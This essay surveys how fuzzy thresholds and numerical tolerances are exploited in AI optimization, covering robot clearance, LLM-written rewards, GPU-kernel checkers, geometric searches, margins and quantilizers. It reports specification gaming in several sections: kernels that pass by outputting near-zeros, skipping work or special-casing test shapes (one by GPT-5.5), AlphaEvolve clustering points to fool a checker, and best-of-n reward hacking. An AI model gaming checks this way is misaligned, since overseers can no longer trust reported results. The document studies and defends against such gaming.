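The game loss falls as the agent learns to earn more reward, c sets the penalty's strength, and t/T is the fraction of training completed. The penalty stays constant if γ is 0 and fades steadily to zero if γ is 1, so with γ at 1 and c at 0.3, its weight is 0.15 halfway through training. In the vase example, a penalty of zero let the threshold collapse. GRAIL is partly protected against this because each training adjustment also gets smaller during the run, so the networks can't change much by the time the penalty is gone.

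The agent is trained in two stages because it can't tell which rules are useful until it knows what their words mean, and it learns the words only by using the rules. In the first stage, Shindo and colleagues removed all enemies, fixed the importance of each rule, and rewarded only major achievements such as reaching the child. In the second, they froze the learned meanings and restored the full game. They also added a second neural network that chooses moves from the screen image, and a module that decides how much control to give that network.

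The average scores in the first stage for two of the games were as follows:

| How the agent got its spatial relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None (neural network without rules) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Written by human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by GPT-4o and left unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Written by Claude and left unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward without a penalty | 1,280 | 953 |
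| Learned with GPT-4o's definitions as a guide | 3,540 | 874 |
| Learned with Claude's definitions as a guide | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither the language model's definitions nor the reward was enough alone, but together they nearly matched the experts. In Seaquest, the penalty made little difference, and the agent guided by GPT-4o scored lower than the one with no penalty. In Skiing, the agent guided by Claude scored best, at −5,021, but the agent guided by GPT-4o scored −5,253, slightly worse than the −5,171 it scored with GPT-4o's definitions unchanged. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

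Maps of the learned meanings help explain the improvement in Kangaroo. GPT-4o's version of "left of the ladder" covered nearly the full width of each floor but too little of its height, while Claude's covered nearly the full height but did not extend far enough from the ladder. Training corrected both errors. In Skiing, with Claude's guidance, "left of the flag" came to mean roughly "to the left of the flag and not yet level with it", which departs from the ordinary meaning in a way a skier would understand.

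Shindo and colleagues tested the penalty in the first stage of Kangaroo, setting its strength c to 0.3 and 1.0 and either keeping it constant or fading it. Agents reached more goals as their definitions moved away from the language model's. Fading the penalty made them learn faster and made the choice of c matter less. The result supports using the language model's definition as a starting point, but it doesn't show that every change improved the definition, because a definition can also raise the score by moving away from what the word means.

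Some of the learned meanings were wrong. "Left of the ladder" sometimes applied to a player on a different platform. The meaning of "on the ladder" shifted towards the top platform, even for lower ladders, so a player far above a ladder could count as being on it. Shindo and colleagues think the large reward for reaching the top probably caused this. These errors typically appeared when c was too low, and agents that made them could still earn reasonable scores. Anyone who trusted the rule "if on the ladder, climb" as an explanation of the agent's behaviour would be misled.

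### Scores and goals in the full game

In the second stage, higher scores often came with fewer completed goals. In Kangaroo, the agent guided by Claude had the highest average score, 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with expert definitions scored highest, at 4,706, but never rescued all the divers, which the agent guided by GPT-4o did about once per game. Completing a level earned 20 points and every other reward earned 1, so an agent could do well by collecting many small rewards. Freezing the meaning of "left of the ladder" doesn't prevent this, because the second network and the module that allocates control still learn from the same reward.

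In the full game of Seaquest, one rule gives control to the second network when an enemy is close by. The learned region for "close by an enemy" spread out sideways, which Shindo and colleagues attribute to enemies entering from both sides of the screen. They present this as a meaning learned in the second stage, although they also say that they froze the meanings from the first stage, which had no enemies. If the full game did shape the region, it could also have spread simply because the second network scored better than the rules in those positions. "Close by" would then mean "where the second network should take over", and reward alone wouldn't show whether the agent had learned this or a better understanding of distance.

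In GRAIL, the learned meanings are part of the agent's rules for choosing moves, while the game calculates the score. If a word's meaning drifts, the agent can play differently, but the drift can't make a failed game count as a success. In AGILE and the robot experiments, the learned meaning determined the reward itself, so an error in it could reward the agent for failing.

### Rewards written by language models

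Language models can also write the reward. Eureka (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions as code, trained agents on them, and used the results to improve them. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's rewards matched those of human experts in 83% of 29 test environments. Revising the rewards seems to help. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) found that a language model's unrefined rewards generally did worse than refined ones, and its method raised success on a cube-picking task from 28.6% to 86.2%.

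In such a system, the language model proposes distances and weights as part of the code, and the search keeps the versions that lead to better results. But measuring the results requires another test, which often has its own distance threshold. *RDA* (2026) uses each benchmark's success test, such as whether an object is within a set tolerance of its target, and separately measures whether the robot followed the instruction. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) warns that one person usually writes the task description and another the success test, so the two may conflict. It shows that a language model can write the success test too, in which case the model also sets the threshold for judging whether its own reward worked.

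Distance from people is the main concern in Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, where a simulated robot crosses a 12 m square among up to 20 people. A language model started from a simple reward and revised it over many rounds. The final rewards penalized the robot more heavily the closer it came to a person. Compared with a hand-made reward for the same kind of robot, the results were as follows:

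| Measure | Hand-made reward | EvoNav |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 89.35% | 93.22% |
| Hit a person | 7.88% | 4.47% |
| Time spent in people's predicted paths | 4.18% | 7.71% |
| Average closest distance to a person | 0.44 m | 0.42 m |

The robot hit fewer people but spent almost twice as much time where people were about to walk. With two other methods that use language models, including Eureka, the robot also spent more than 7% of its time there. EvoNav's first round of selection ranked rewards by success, progress and collisions, but not by whether the robot kept a comfortable distance. As with the vase, the search may have sacrificed that distance because the ranking didn't count it. But a better robot may also spend longer near people because it gets through crowds where a worse one would crash or run out of time. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

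### A threshold that decides a finding

Researchers face the same choice of distance when they describe what a robot did. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, studied GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In their simulated tasks, the robot has to pick up one of two bowls and put it on a plate. The instruction identifies the bowl by a landmark, such as "next to the ramekin". They replaced the landmark's name with synonyms or made-up words and counted how often the gripper approached the right bowl, which they defined as coming within 10 cm of it. They also reported the counts for 6 and 15 cm:

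| Landmark and replacement | Attempts | Within 6 cm | Within 10 cm | Within 15 cm | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramekin, synonyms | 250 | 37 | 225 | 247 | 32 |
| Ramekin, made-up words | 151 | 119 | 149 | 151 | 107 |
| Cabinet, synonyms | 250 | 156 | 223 | 250 | 169 |
| Cabinet, made-up words | 150 | 2 | 4 | 68 | 2 |
| Drawer, synonyms | 250 | 167 | 250 | 250 | 239 |

With synonyms for "ramekin", the robot rarely completed the task, and the threshold determines what seems to have gone wrong. At 6 cm, it counted as approaching the right bowl in 15% of attempts, so it apparently failed to go to the bowl. At 10 cm, it counted as approaching in 90% of attempts, so it apparently found the bowl but couldn't finish the task. An engineer might respond to the first result by working on how the robot understands words, and to the second by working on how it grasps. The results differ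 because the gripper's closest distance to the bowl was between 6 and 10 cm in 188 attempts.

Neither of the other thresholds works well on every task. When the bowl was in a drawer, the robot completed 239 attempts with synonyms but came within 6 cm of the bowl in only 167, so a 6 cm threshold would count at least 72 successful attempts as never having approached it. The distance is measured to a fixed point on the bowl, so the gripper can presumably hold the rim and still be more than 6 cm away. A 15 cm threshold can be too loose. On the cabinet task, it raises the number of approaches with made-up words from 4 to 68, although the robot completed only 2 of those attempts.

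Kurihara and Sunamoto's main claim is that the robot uses a synonym's meaning to choose a bowl but may still fail the task. They base this on the cabinet task and a matching one with a stove, where synonyms led to the right bowl far more often than made-up words at all three distance thresholds. They leave out the ramekin task because made-up words worked better there than synonyms. The explanation of individual failures is less secure because it depends on the threshold. Of the 81 failed attempts with synonyms on the cabinet task, 27 never approached either bowl at the 10 cm threshold, but all 81 approached the right one at 15 cm.

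## "Close enough" in numerical checks of AI-written code

"Close to" can also describe two numbers. A programmer testing a program often has to decide whether its answer is close enough to the right one to count as correct. Programmers call the allowed error a numerical tolerance, which is unrelated to the tolerance principle in the sorites. The owner of the vase could not say exactly what she wanted, but here the program is supposed to compute a definite mathematical function. The test still needs a tolerance because correct programs rarely agree to the last digit.

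### Why correct answers differ

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after every step, so the order of a sum matters. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts, computes them at the same time and combines the results. Its answer therefore usually differs slightly from the one a program gets by adding the numbers one by one, though neither has a bug.

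The usual test compares each number in the output with a trusted reference value:

|output − reference| ≤ absolute allowance + relative allowance × |reference|

If the absolute and relative allowances are both 0.01, an output may be off by 2.01 when the reference is 200, and by 0.015 when it is 0.5. The absolute allowance is needed when the reference is at or near zero, because the relative allowance is then so small that even a tiny rounding error would fail the check without it.

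### A tensor of zeros

KernelBench is a widely used set of 250 problems in which language models write kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. Each problem includes a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the model has to write a faster one with the same output. KernelBench sets both allowances to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers, which hold fewer digits.

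Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that with an allowance of 0.01, a tensor (an array of numbers) consisting only of zeros passes 4 of the 60 problems they examined:

| Problem | Largest correct value | Zeros pass at 0.0001 | Zeros pass at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
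| Minimum | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

When the output is zero, its error equals the size of the reference value, so the output passes whenever that size is below about 0.0101. The relative allowance can't prevent this because the test adds it to the absolute allowance, and adding it can only make the test more lenient.

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. KernelBench's rows have 393,216 entries, so the average fraction is about 0.0000025, four thousand times smaller than the allowed error of 0.01. Two wrong kernels therefore passed the check. One applied softmax separately to each of the 384 blocks of 1,024 entries in a row, so every row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its entries were hundreds of times too large but still off by far less than 0.01. It scored 1.741 times the baseline speed, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues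 thought it was their best result.

The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283 times the baseline speed. It was investigated only because that speed is physically impossible for an operation that spends most of its time moving data. KernelBench's separate check for cheating looks for calls to ready-made library functions, and neither kernel made any.

The kernels came from ordinary sampling, using models that nobody had trained against this score. Agarwal and colleagues warn that others may well use the benchmark as a reward in reinforcement learning. Even without such training, ranking the passing kernels by speed is a weak kind of search and favours kernels that skip required computation.

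*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that when agents worked on making kernels faster, its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for exploits. The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was to calculate with fewer digits than the problem specified and then convert the result back to the longer format. Accuracy beyond the tolerance slows the kernel and earns no credit, just as extra clearance from the vase only lengthened the robot's path.

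These low-precision kernels are also harder to judge than the two softmax kernels. A softmax row that adds up to 384 is clearly wrong, but an answer that is right to three digits may be good enough for some users. *SOL-ExecBench* applies a rule that rejects all of the low-precision kernels.

### Why no single number works

A smaller allowance would catch the zeros, but it would also reject correct programs. In *MKEvolve*, Yoo, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the largest errors of correct 32-bit GPU code, which ranged from a few billionths for softmax to about a thousandth for convolution. For one matrix multiplication, input values ten times as large produced errors about a hundred times as large, and the errors also grew with the size of the matrix.

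They then planted bugs in two parts of a language model, both using 16-bit numbers. One was attention, which determines how much each word draws on the words before it, and the other was the feed-forward block that usually comes next. They ran each version 20 times and compared only the final output with the reference:

| Absolute allowance | Correct attention outputs rejected | Attention bugs never caught | Correct feed-forward outputs rejected | Feed-forward bugs never caught |
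|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 6 |

An allowance of 0.001 rejects every output, correct or not, so it catches every bug. An allowance of 0.01 is usable for attention, though it misses two bugs. However, it rejects every correct output of the feed-forward block.

For some bugs, no allowance can accept every correct output and reject every wrong one. Yoo and colleagues test for this by subtracting the largest error of the correct code from the smallest error of the buggy code. A negative result means the two ranges overlap. This happened with a bug that replaced one function in the feed-forward block with an approximation that takes less computation.

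### Calibrated allowances

Yoo and colleagues had more success checking each step of the calculation separately. For each step, they ran correct code 20 times and set the allowed error at the largest error observed plus three standard deviations. This caught four of the five attention bugs (one of them in only 12 of 20 runs) and five of the six feed-forward bugs, without rejecting any correct 16-bit output. Checking early helps because later steps can shrink an error until it looks like rounding.

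In both blocks, the undetected bug was a running total kept in 16 bits instead of 32. Its errors overlapped with those of correct code at every step, so the problem was again low precision.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) also uses a separate allowance for each operation and number format, and compares outputs with a 64-bit reference. Its checker caught all nine faulty kernels in a small collection and passed all fifteen correct ones. A companion paper, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026), fitted the allowances to the errors of correct runs. The share of faulty kernels caught rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, but the number of correct ones rejected rose from 0 to 20 out of 1,882.

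Fitting also requires code that someone already knows to be correct. Shah and Shrestha instead derive an allowance from the way rounding errors build up in a sum:

allowance ≈ 4 × ε × √N × scale

Here ε is the relative rounding error of one step, N is the number of terms, and the scale is the typical size of the values. For 10,000 terms of about size 1, stored as 32-bit numbers, ε is roughly 0.00000012 and the allowance is about 0.00005.

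### Relative error and invariants

Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the size of the whole error by the size of the whole correct output and requiring the result to be below 2%, where "size" means the square root of the sum of the squares. A tensor of zeros always scores 100%, however small the correct values are, and the kernel whose rows added up to 384 would score about 38,000%.

Dividing each entry's error by its correct value would be riskier, because when that value is very close to zero, a harmless rounding error becomes an enormous relative error. An earlier version of the check made three correct convolutions look wrong by a factor of 100 billion.

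Dividing by the size of the whole output fails only if the whole output is zero, but KernelBench contains three problems whose output is always zero. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identified and removed them. One of these problems subtracts a number from itself, so code that just returns zeros is correct and can score a speedup of 30 to 200 times.

A second repair is to compare how much of the output the kernel filled in with how much of the reference is nonzero. A third is to test invariants, properties that every correct answer must have, such as softmax rows that add up to 1. Agarwal and colleagues write that any one of their three checks detects both wrong kernels. But the second check seems to miss the slower kernel, whose rows could add up to exactly 384 only if it had filled in every block.

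An invariant is also weak on its own. A kernel that wrote 1/393,216 in every position would pass the row test without reading its input. On KernelBench's random inputs, its relative error would be about 28%, so it would fail the first check.

### Checks that need no allowance

Some of Shah and Shrestha's twelve checks use no tolerance. One puts infinities and "not a number" markers (which computers use for results such as 0/0) into the input and requires the kernel's output to have them in the same places as the reference output. Another runs the kernel five times and requires bit-for-bit identical output.

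Of 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system had already accepted, 1,043 (39.5%) failed the checks in a way that no choice of tolerance could excuse. Most of these had replaced an infinity or a "not a number" marker with an ordinary number. Without the check for this fault, the figure falls to 229, or 8.7%.

Those kernels may never have been meant to handle such inputs. Shah and Shrestha answer that each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, so it should behave as that module does. That is reasonable for a replacement that anyone might install, though a kernel that mishandles infinities would do little harm to a user whose data never contains them. The check for identical output is also debatable, because a kernel can fail it by adding numbers in a different order on each run, even if every answer is accurate. A designer who removes the tolerance no longer has to choose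 a number, but still has to decide what the check should require.

### The ReLU shortcut

The largest speedup in *KernelBench-Verified* exploited the choice of test inputs, not the tolerance for error. ReLU is an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. KernelBench tested it only on numbers between 0 and 1, for which the correct output is the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the dimensions used in the test, and did the real calculation otherwise. This kernel scored 374 times the baseline speed.

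The shortcut's output was exactly right on every test input, so it would have passed even with a tolerance of zero. Zhang and colleagues caught it by repeating the test with the inputs negated, tripled and divided by 100. These changes would not have caught the softmax zeros, because the correct softmax values stay below 0.00001 in all four versions of the test, and Zhang and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.001 for 32-bit numbers.

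### Overlapping circles

AI systems also search for mathematical objects, and the programs that check the results often include a tolerance. "These circles do not overlap" is an exact condition, but with rounded coordinates a computer can't reliably distinguish circles that touch from circles that overlap slightly. An exact condition can also leave a search without usable candidates. Aggarwal (2025), looking for arrangements of points exactly 1 apart, notes that randomly placed points have no chance of being useful. Accepting any distance within a small ε of 1 fixes this, but also admits some arrangements that don't meet the original condition.

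One popular problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs, reached 2.63586276 with a checker that allows no overlap. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) used a checker that allows errors of up to 0.000001. Its packing scored 2.635983283, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025).

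Shrinking every radius by 0.00000001 repaired the packing. For 26 circles, this lowers the score by 0.00000026, a tiny fraction of the lead over AlphaEvolve. A new run with the exact checker reached 2.635977709, slightly less than the repaired packing, so searching with a tolerance and repairing afterwards did no harm here. *ThetaEvolve* recommends the same repair.

The tolerance matters more when competing scores are closer. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists an AlphaEvolve packing with a score of 2.635983085. *ShinkaEvolve*'s packing scores higher than this before the repair and slightly lower afterwards.

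Searches can use the tolerance openly. For a similar problem, *SpecEvo* (2026) advises the language model to keep the centres of two circles at least as far apart as the sum of their radii "minus the tolerance". The checker does accept this, but a packing that uses the tolerance has overlapping circles until somebody shrinks them.

### Spheres that cannot shrink

Shrinking does not work for the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Bianchi and colleagues run EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents work on open problems and build on each other's results. The record in 11 dimensions was 593 spheres. In April 2026, an agent submitted a promising arrangement of 594, but some of the spheres overlapped slightly, according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026).

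Other agents reduced the overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect, and the organisers had to upgrade the checker to 80 digits. The arrangement was still invalid, since the spheres must all be the same size and must not overlap at all. An agent then noticed that certain products of the coordinates were very close to whole numbers and rounded them to those numbers. This removed the overlap and gave a provably valid arrangement. With further work, the agents reached 604 spheres.

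That near-miss was valuable because an exact solution lay next to it, but not every near-miss has one nearby. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve to look for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved, recalls in *math discovery at scale* that their first checker accepted distances that were only approximately equal. AlphaEvolve moved points very close together. If four corners lie within a billionth of each other, any other corner is equally far from all four to within a billionth, so two tight clusters of four are enough to pass. A tolerance relative to the distances would not have helped, because the clusters can be far apart. The mathematicians changed the scoring to prevent this.

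The surest fix is to use approximate arithmetic only to find a candidate, then prove that the candidate works. *First Order Geometry of Equilateral Small Polygons* (2026) proves each equality with exact algebra. For strict inequalities, it uses interval arithmetic, which replaces every rounded number with a range certain to contain the true value. If the whole range for the gap between two circles lies above zero, the circles do not overlap. No range, however narrow, can prove that the circles touch, because it would also allow a tiny gap or overlap.

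## Margins, cautious concepts and weaker optimization

Shrinking every circle slightly guarantees that no two circles overlap. A robot's designer can similarly ask for more clearance than the owner needs. The extra clearance protects the vase against steering and measurement errors, but it doesn't help if the threshold is in the wrong place or the objective leaves something out. Designers have other remedies for those problems, but each requires information they may not have.

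### Safety margins

Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 m from the vase, and its actual clearance differs from the planned one by a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 cm. The shortest permitted path has a planned clearance of exactly 1 m, so a robot that follows it comes too close on half of its trips.

Only 1% of normally distributed errors fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. To limit violations to 1% of trips, the robot therefore needs 23.3 cm of extra planned clearance, which adds about 10 cm to the path. Limiting them to one trip in a million requires 47.5 cm of extra clearance, which adds about 24 cm to the path.

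Satellite engineers have the same problem. Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, looked for the design that would keep a communications satellite in its working position for the most years. Two limits were active at the optimum, one on how long the satellite takes to reach its orbit and one on how much propellant it carries. When the researchers added realistic uncertainty, the best design broke each of these limits about half the time. They then tried margins of one, two and three standard deviations:

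| Method | Breaks time limit | Breaks propellant limit | Working life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 50.45% | 50.30% | 20.43 years |
| 1 standard deviation | 17.70% | 16.39% | 20.08 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 1.46% | 1.89% | 19.74 years |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.00% | 0.01% | 19.41 years |
| Limiting the probability of failure | 0.00% | 0.26% | 20.09 years |

For the last row, they dropped the fixed margins and had the optimizer estimate the probability of breaking each limit as it searched. Each step took about 100 times as long, but the satellite lost only four months of working life instead of a year. The comparison with the widest margin slightly favors the new design, because the widest-margin design breaks the propellant limit less often. The new design still does better on all three measures than the one with a margin of two standard deviations.

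A margin calculated from the normal distribution is too small if large errors are more common than that distribution implies. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) tested margins for a system that uses cameras to predict where a person near a robot will be. Margins based on recorded errors met the target of a chance of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour, but margins from the normal distribution did not.

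Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to set the margin. In its simplest form, the designer records the errors on 99 test trips and sets the margin at the largest one. If the next trip happens under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being the largest and exceeding the margin. This works whatever the shape of the error distribution, but reducing that chance to one in a million would take 999,999 test trips, and the guarantee no longer holds if conditions change, for example because someone waxes the floor.

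With a margin, the robot plans to pass at 1.233 m every time, because the shortest-path search follows the padded limit as closely as it followed the original one. If the owner wanted 1.5 m, the robot still comes too close on 99.6% of its trips. A constant error is worse than a random one. If the sensor always overstates the distance by 20 cm, the robot breaks even the 1 m rule on about 37% of trips.

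### When the threshold itself is uncertain

A designer who isn't sure what the owner means by "away from the vase" can assign probabilities to several thresholds, such as 10% to 0.5 m, 40% to 1 m, 30% to 1.5 m and 20% to 2 m. The designer could then use the most likely threshold, require the robot to meet all four, or average over them. To average, the planner maximizes the probability of satisfying the owner minus the path length in metres. This gives satisfying the owner the same weight as saving 1 m of driving.

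Now suppose a colleague points out that some people might mean 2.4 m, and the designer adds this threshold with a probability of 1%, scaling the others down to make room. The three rules give these clearances and path lengths:

| Rule | Four thresholds | With 2.4 m added |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely threshold | 1 m (path 10.20 m) | 1 m (path 10.20 m) |
| Average | 1.5 m (path 10.45 m) | 1.5 m (path 10.45 m) |
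| Meet every threshold | 2 m (path 10.81 m) | 2.4 m (path 11.18 m) |

Requiring the robot to meet every threshold the designer considered moves it to the strictest one, however unlikely that threshold is. A designer who couldn't justify 1 m as the meaning of "away" must now justify 2 m as the most that anyone could mean by it. This is just as hard, because the limit on what a vague word could mean is itself vague (higher-order vagueness).

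Averaging is less sensitive to unlikely possibilities, but it accepts some failures from the start. At 1.5 m, the robot has an 80% chance of satisfying the owner. Raising this to 100% would take another 36 cm of driving, but the planner treats the extra 20 percentage points as worth only 20 cm of driving.

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, compared similar rules on a robot arm that sets a dinner table. Some of the dishes stack, so the robot has to put them down in the right order. The researchers inferred the task's requirements from 30 demonstrations, which left 25 candidate versions, and the correct one was only the fourth most likely.

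When the robot followed the most likely version, it made ordering mistakes in 8 of 20 trials, because that version omitted one of the constraints. When it maximized the probability-weighted average, it made none in 20 trials and 3 in 20,000 simulated trials, but it varied its order less. It used 1,962 different orders in the simulations, compared with more than 4,200 when it ignored the least likely versions and made 5 to 13 mistakes.

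The rules can also conflict when no behaviour satisfies every candidate. In another of their examples, an agent can satisfy either two candidates that have 5% and 15% chances of being the right one, or a third that has an 80% chance. An agent that satisfies as many candidates as possible chooses the first two, which together have only a 20% chance of including the right one. A designer who counts sharpenings without weighting them by probability can make the same mistake by listing several versions of an unlikely reading.

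### Cautious concepts

The designer could also ask the owner for examples instead of listing thresholds. Suppose she approves paths with clearances of 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2 and 2.2 m, and rejects two with clearances of 0.1 and 0.2 m. A threshold of 0.8 m, halfway between the nearest approved path and the farthest rejected one, fits all seven examples. But the optimizer would pass at 0.8 m, a distance she has never judged.

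The Arbital page *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that the system should learn a concept that is simple and includes as few things as possible. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also includes 9⁹⁹⁹, which is unlike any of the examples. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more cautious, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is more cautious still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the most cautious, but it isn't simple and would rule out every new case.

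For the vase, a cautious concept might be "between 1.4 and 2.2 m". The shortest path then has a clearance of 1.4 m and is 27 cm longer than the path at 0.8 m. The optimizer still goes to the edge of the concept, but the owner has now approved that distance.

This depends on the system recording the right features. In Arbital's main example, an AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Showing it a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin as a negative example may not teach it to avoid ricin. A concept drawn closely around good burritos is meant to exclude both, without anyone thinking of every poison. The owner's five approved paths were probably also slow, on a dry floor and with no trailing cable. If the robot records only distance, it can pass 1.4 m from the vase at full speed. If it records everything, it may find no permitted path after she moves the vase to another table.

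The proposal also covers plans. A cautious planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them instead of building tiny machines to assemble it, and it could flag any unusual step for a person to check. Arbital warns that a sufficiently strong search might still find a dangerous case within a simple and cautious concept, so the definition of caution would have to be free of loopholes too.

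In a comment on the proposal, Christiano (2016) argued that designers may not need to build in caution. Suppose a judge decides, given enough time, whether something is a burrito, and the system earns a reward when the judge says yes. Any system that can learn what is definitely a burrito can then earn a high reward by making one. The reward favors the clearest case, because the judge might reject a strange one.

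For the vase, this means choosing the path that the owner would most probably call "away", which may not be the farthest one. The farthest path scrapes along the wall, and she might well reject it. A path 2 m from the vase is already clearly "away", so going farther adds nothing.

Yudkowsky asked in reply whether the judge could be fooled by a poison its makers didn't know about, or whether the system could seize control of the ratings. Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more capable than the system it judges. If the judge checks 1% of the burritos, it can spend 50 times as much effort on each as the system spent making it, and checking adds only 50% to the total effort. He thought this was probably enough but wasn't certain. A weaker judge can be fooled, as the image classifiers in Singh and colleagues' experiments could be.

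### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how hard the optimizer searches, unlike the remedies discussed so far, which change what it aims at. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it.

The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, such as how often people take each path across the room. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score on the objective, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution (the best 10% if q = 0.1), and picks from it at random in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1, it copies people, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer over the actions people take.

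Because the quantilizer spreads its choices over a fraction q of the distribution, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour.

This holds even for costs that nobody wrote down. Suppose again that people cross the room at clearances spread evenly from zero to 2.5 m, and that one crossing in 1,000 breaks the vase for a reason the objective omits, such as a trailing cable. The objective ranks paths that pass the 50 cm test above those that fail, and shorter paths above longer ones:

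| Setting | Clearances chosen | Average path | Highest possible breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (copying people) | 0 to 2.5 m | 10.42 m | 0.1% |
| q = 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.75 m | 10.28 m | 0.2% |
| q = 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.75 m | 10.08 m | 1% |
| q = 0.01 | 0.5 to 0.525 m | 10.05 m | 10% |
| Maximizer | 0.5 m | 10.05 m | 100% |

Mild selection at q = 0.1 provides most of the benefit. Going from there to full maximization shortens the drive by about 3 cm and removes all the protection.

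The second column is less encouraging. With q = 0.1, the robot still passes within 75 cm of the vase on every trip, and within 60 cm on 40% of trips, because many ordinary paths come that close. Quantilizers make bizarre behaviour unlikely because it is rare in the base distribution, but they hardly protect the owner from borderline behaviour, which is common there.

They work better when the objective overrates something rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs from an AI system:

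| Output | Ordinary probability | Flawed score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Ordinary behaviour has an average acceptability of 0.743. A maximizer always chooses C and gets 0.4. The example does not include quantilizers, but we can calculate their results from its numbers. A 0.1-quantilizer's 10% consists of all of C's 2% and 8% from A, so it chooses C a fifth of the time and averages 0.80. With q = 0.5, it chooses C only 4% of the time and averages 0.88. With q = 0.02, it is no better than the maximizer. Finding the best q here requires knowing how common C is, and therefore knowing about the flaw.

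Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that a quantilizer offers the best guarantee if the unwritten part of the goal can make an action much worse than its score but not much better. If the unwritten losses are limited but the gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying people or maximizing. If both are unlimited, only copying offers any guarantee. The vase fits the first case fairly well, since the harm from an unexpected breakage is much greater than any unexpected benefit of a path across a room.

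In three simulated tasks, Carey found that quantilizers always did better than maximizers, which gamed the flawed rewards. For example, an agent controlling a one-legged hopping robot received a reward for leaning forward, and it leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers instead imitated the highest-scoring human attempts, and one with q = 0.01 hopped substantially better than an agent that copied all the attempts. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain copying. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two tasks, so it was a poor guide to where the method would help.

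Researchers have more recently tested weaker selection in language models. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the highest-rated one. No answer can become more than n times as likely as before, so the bound on expected harm is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when the scores were wrong for the highest-rated answers, true quality eventually fell as n rose. Choosing at random, with a preference for higher scores, reduced the damage. Even when the scores were wrong for only the top 5% of answers, this raised true quality by about 10% for n of around 50 or more. But the researchers used the best amount of randomness, and finding it requires some measure of true quality.

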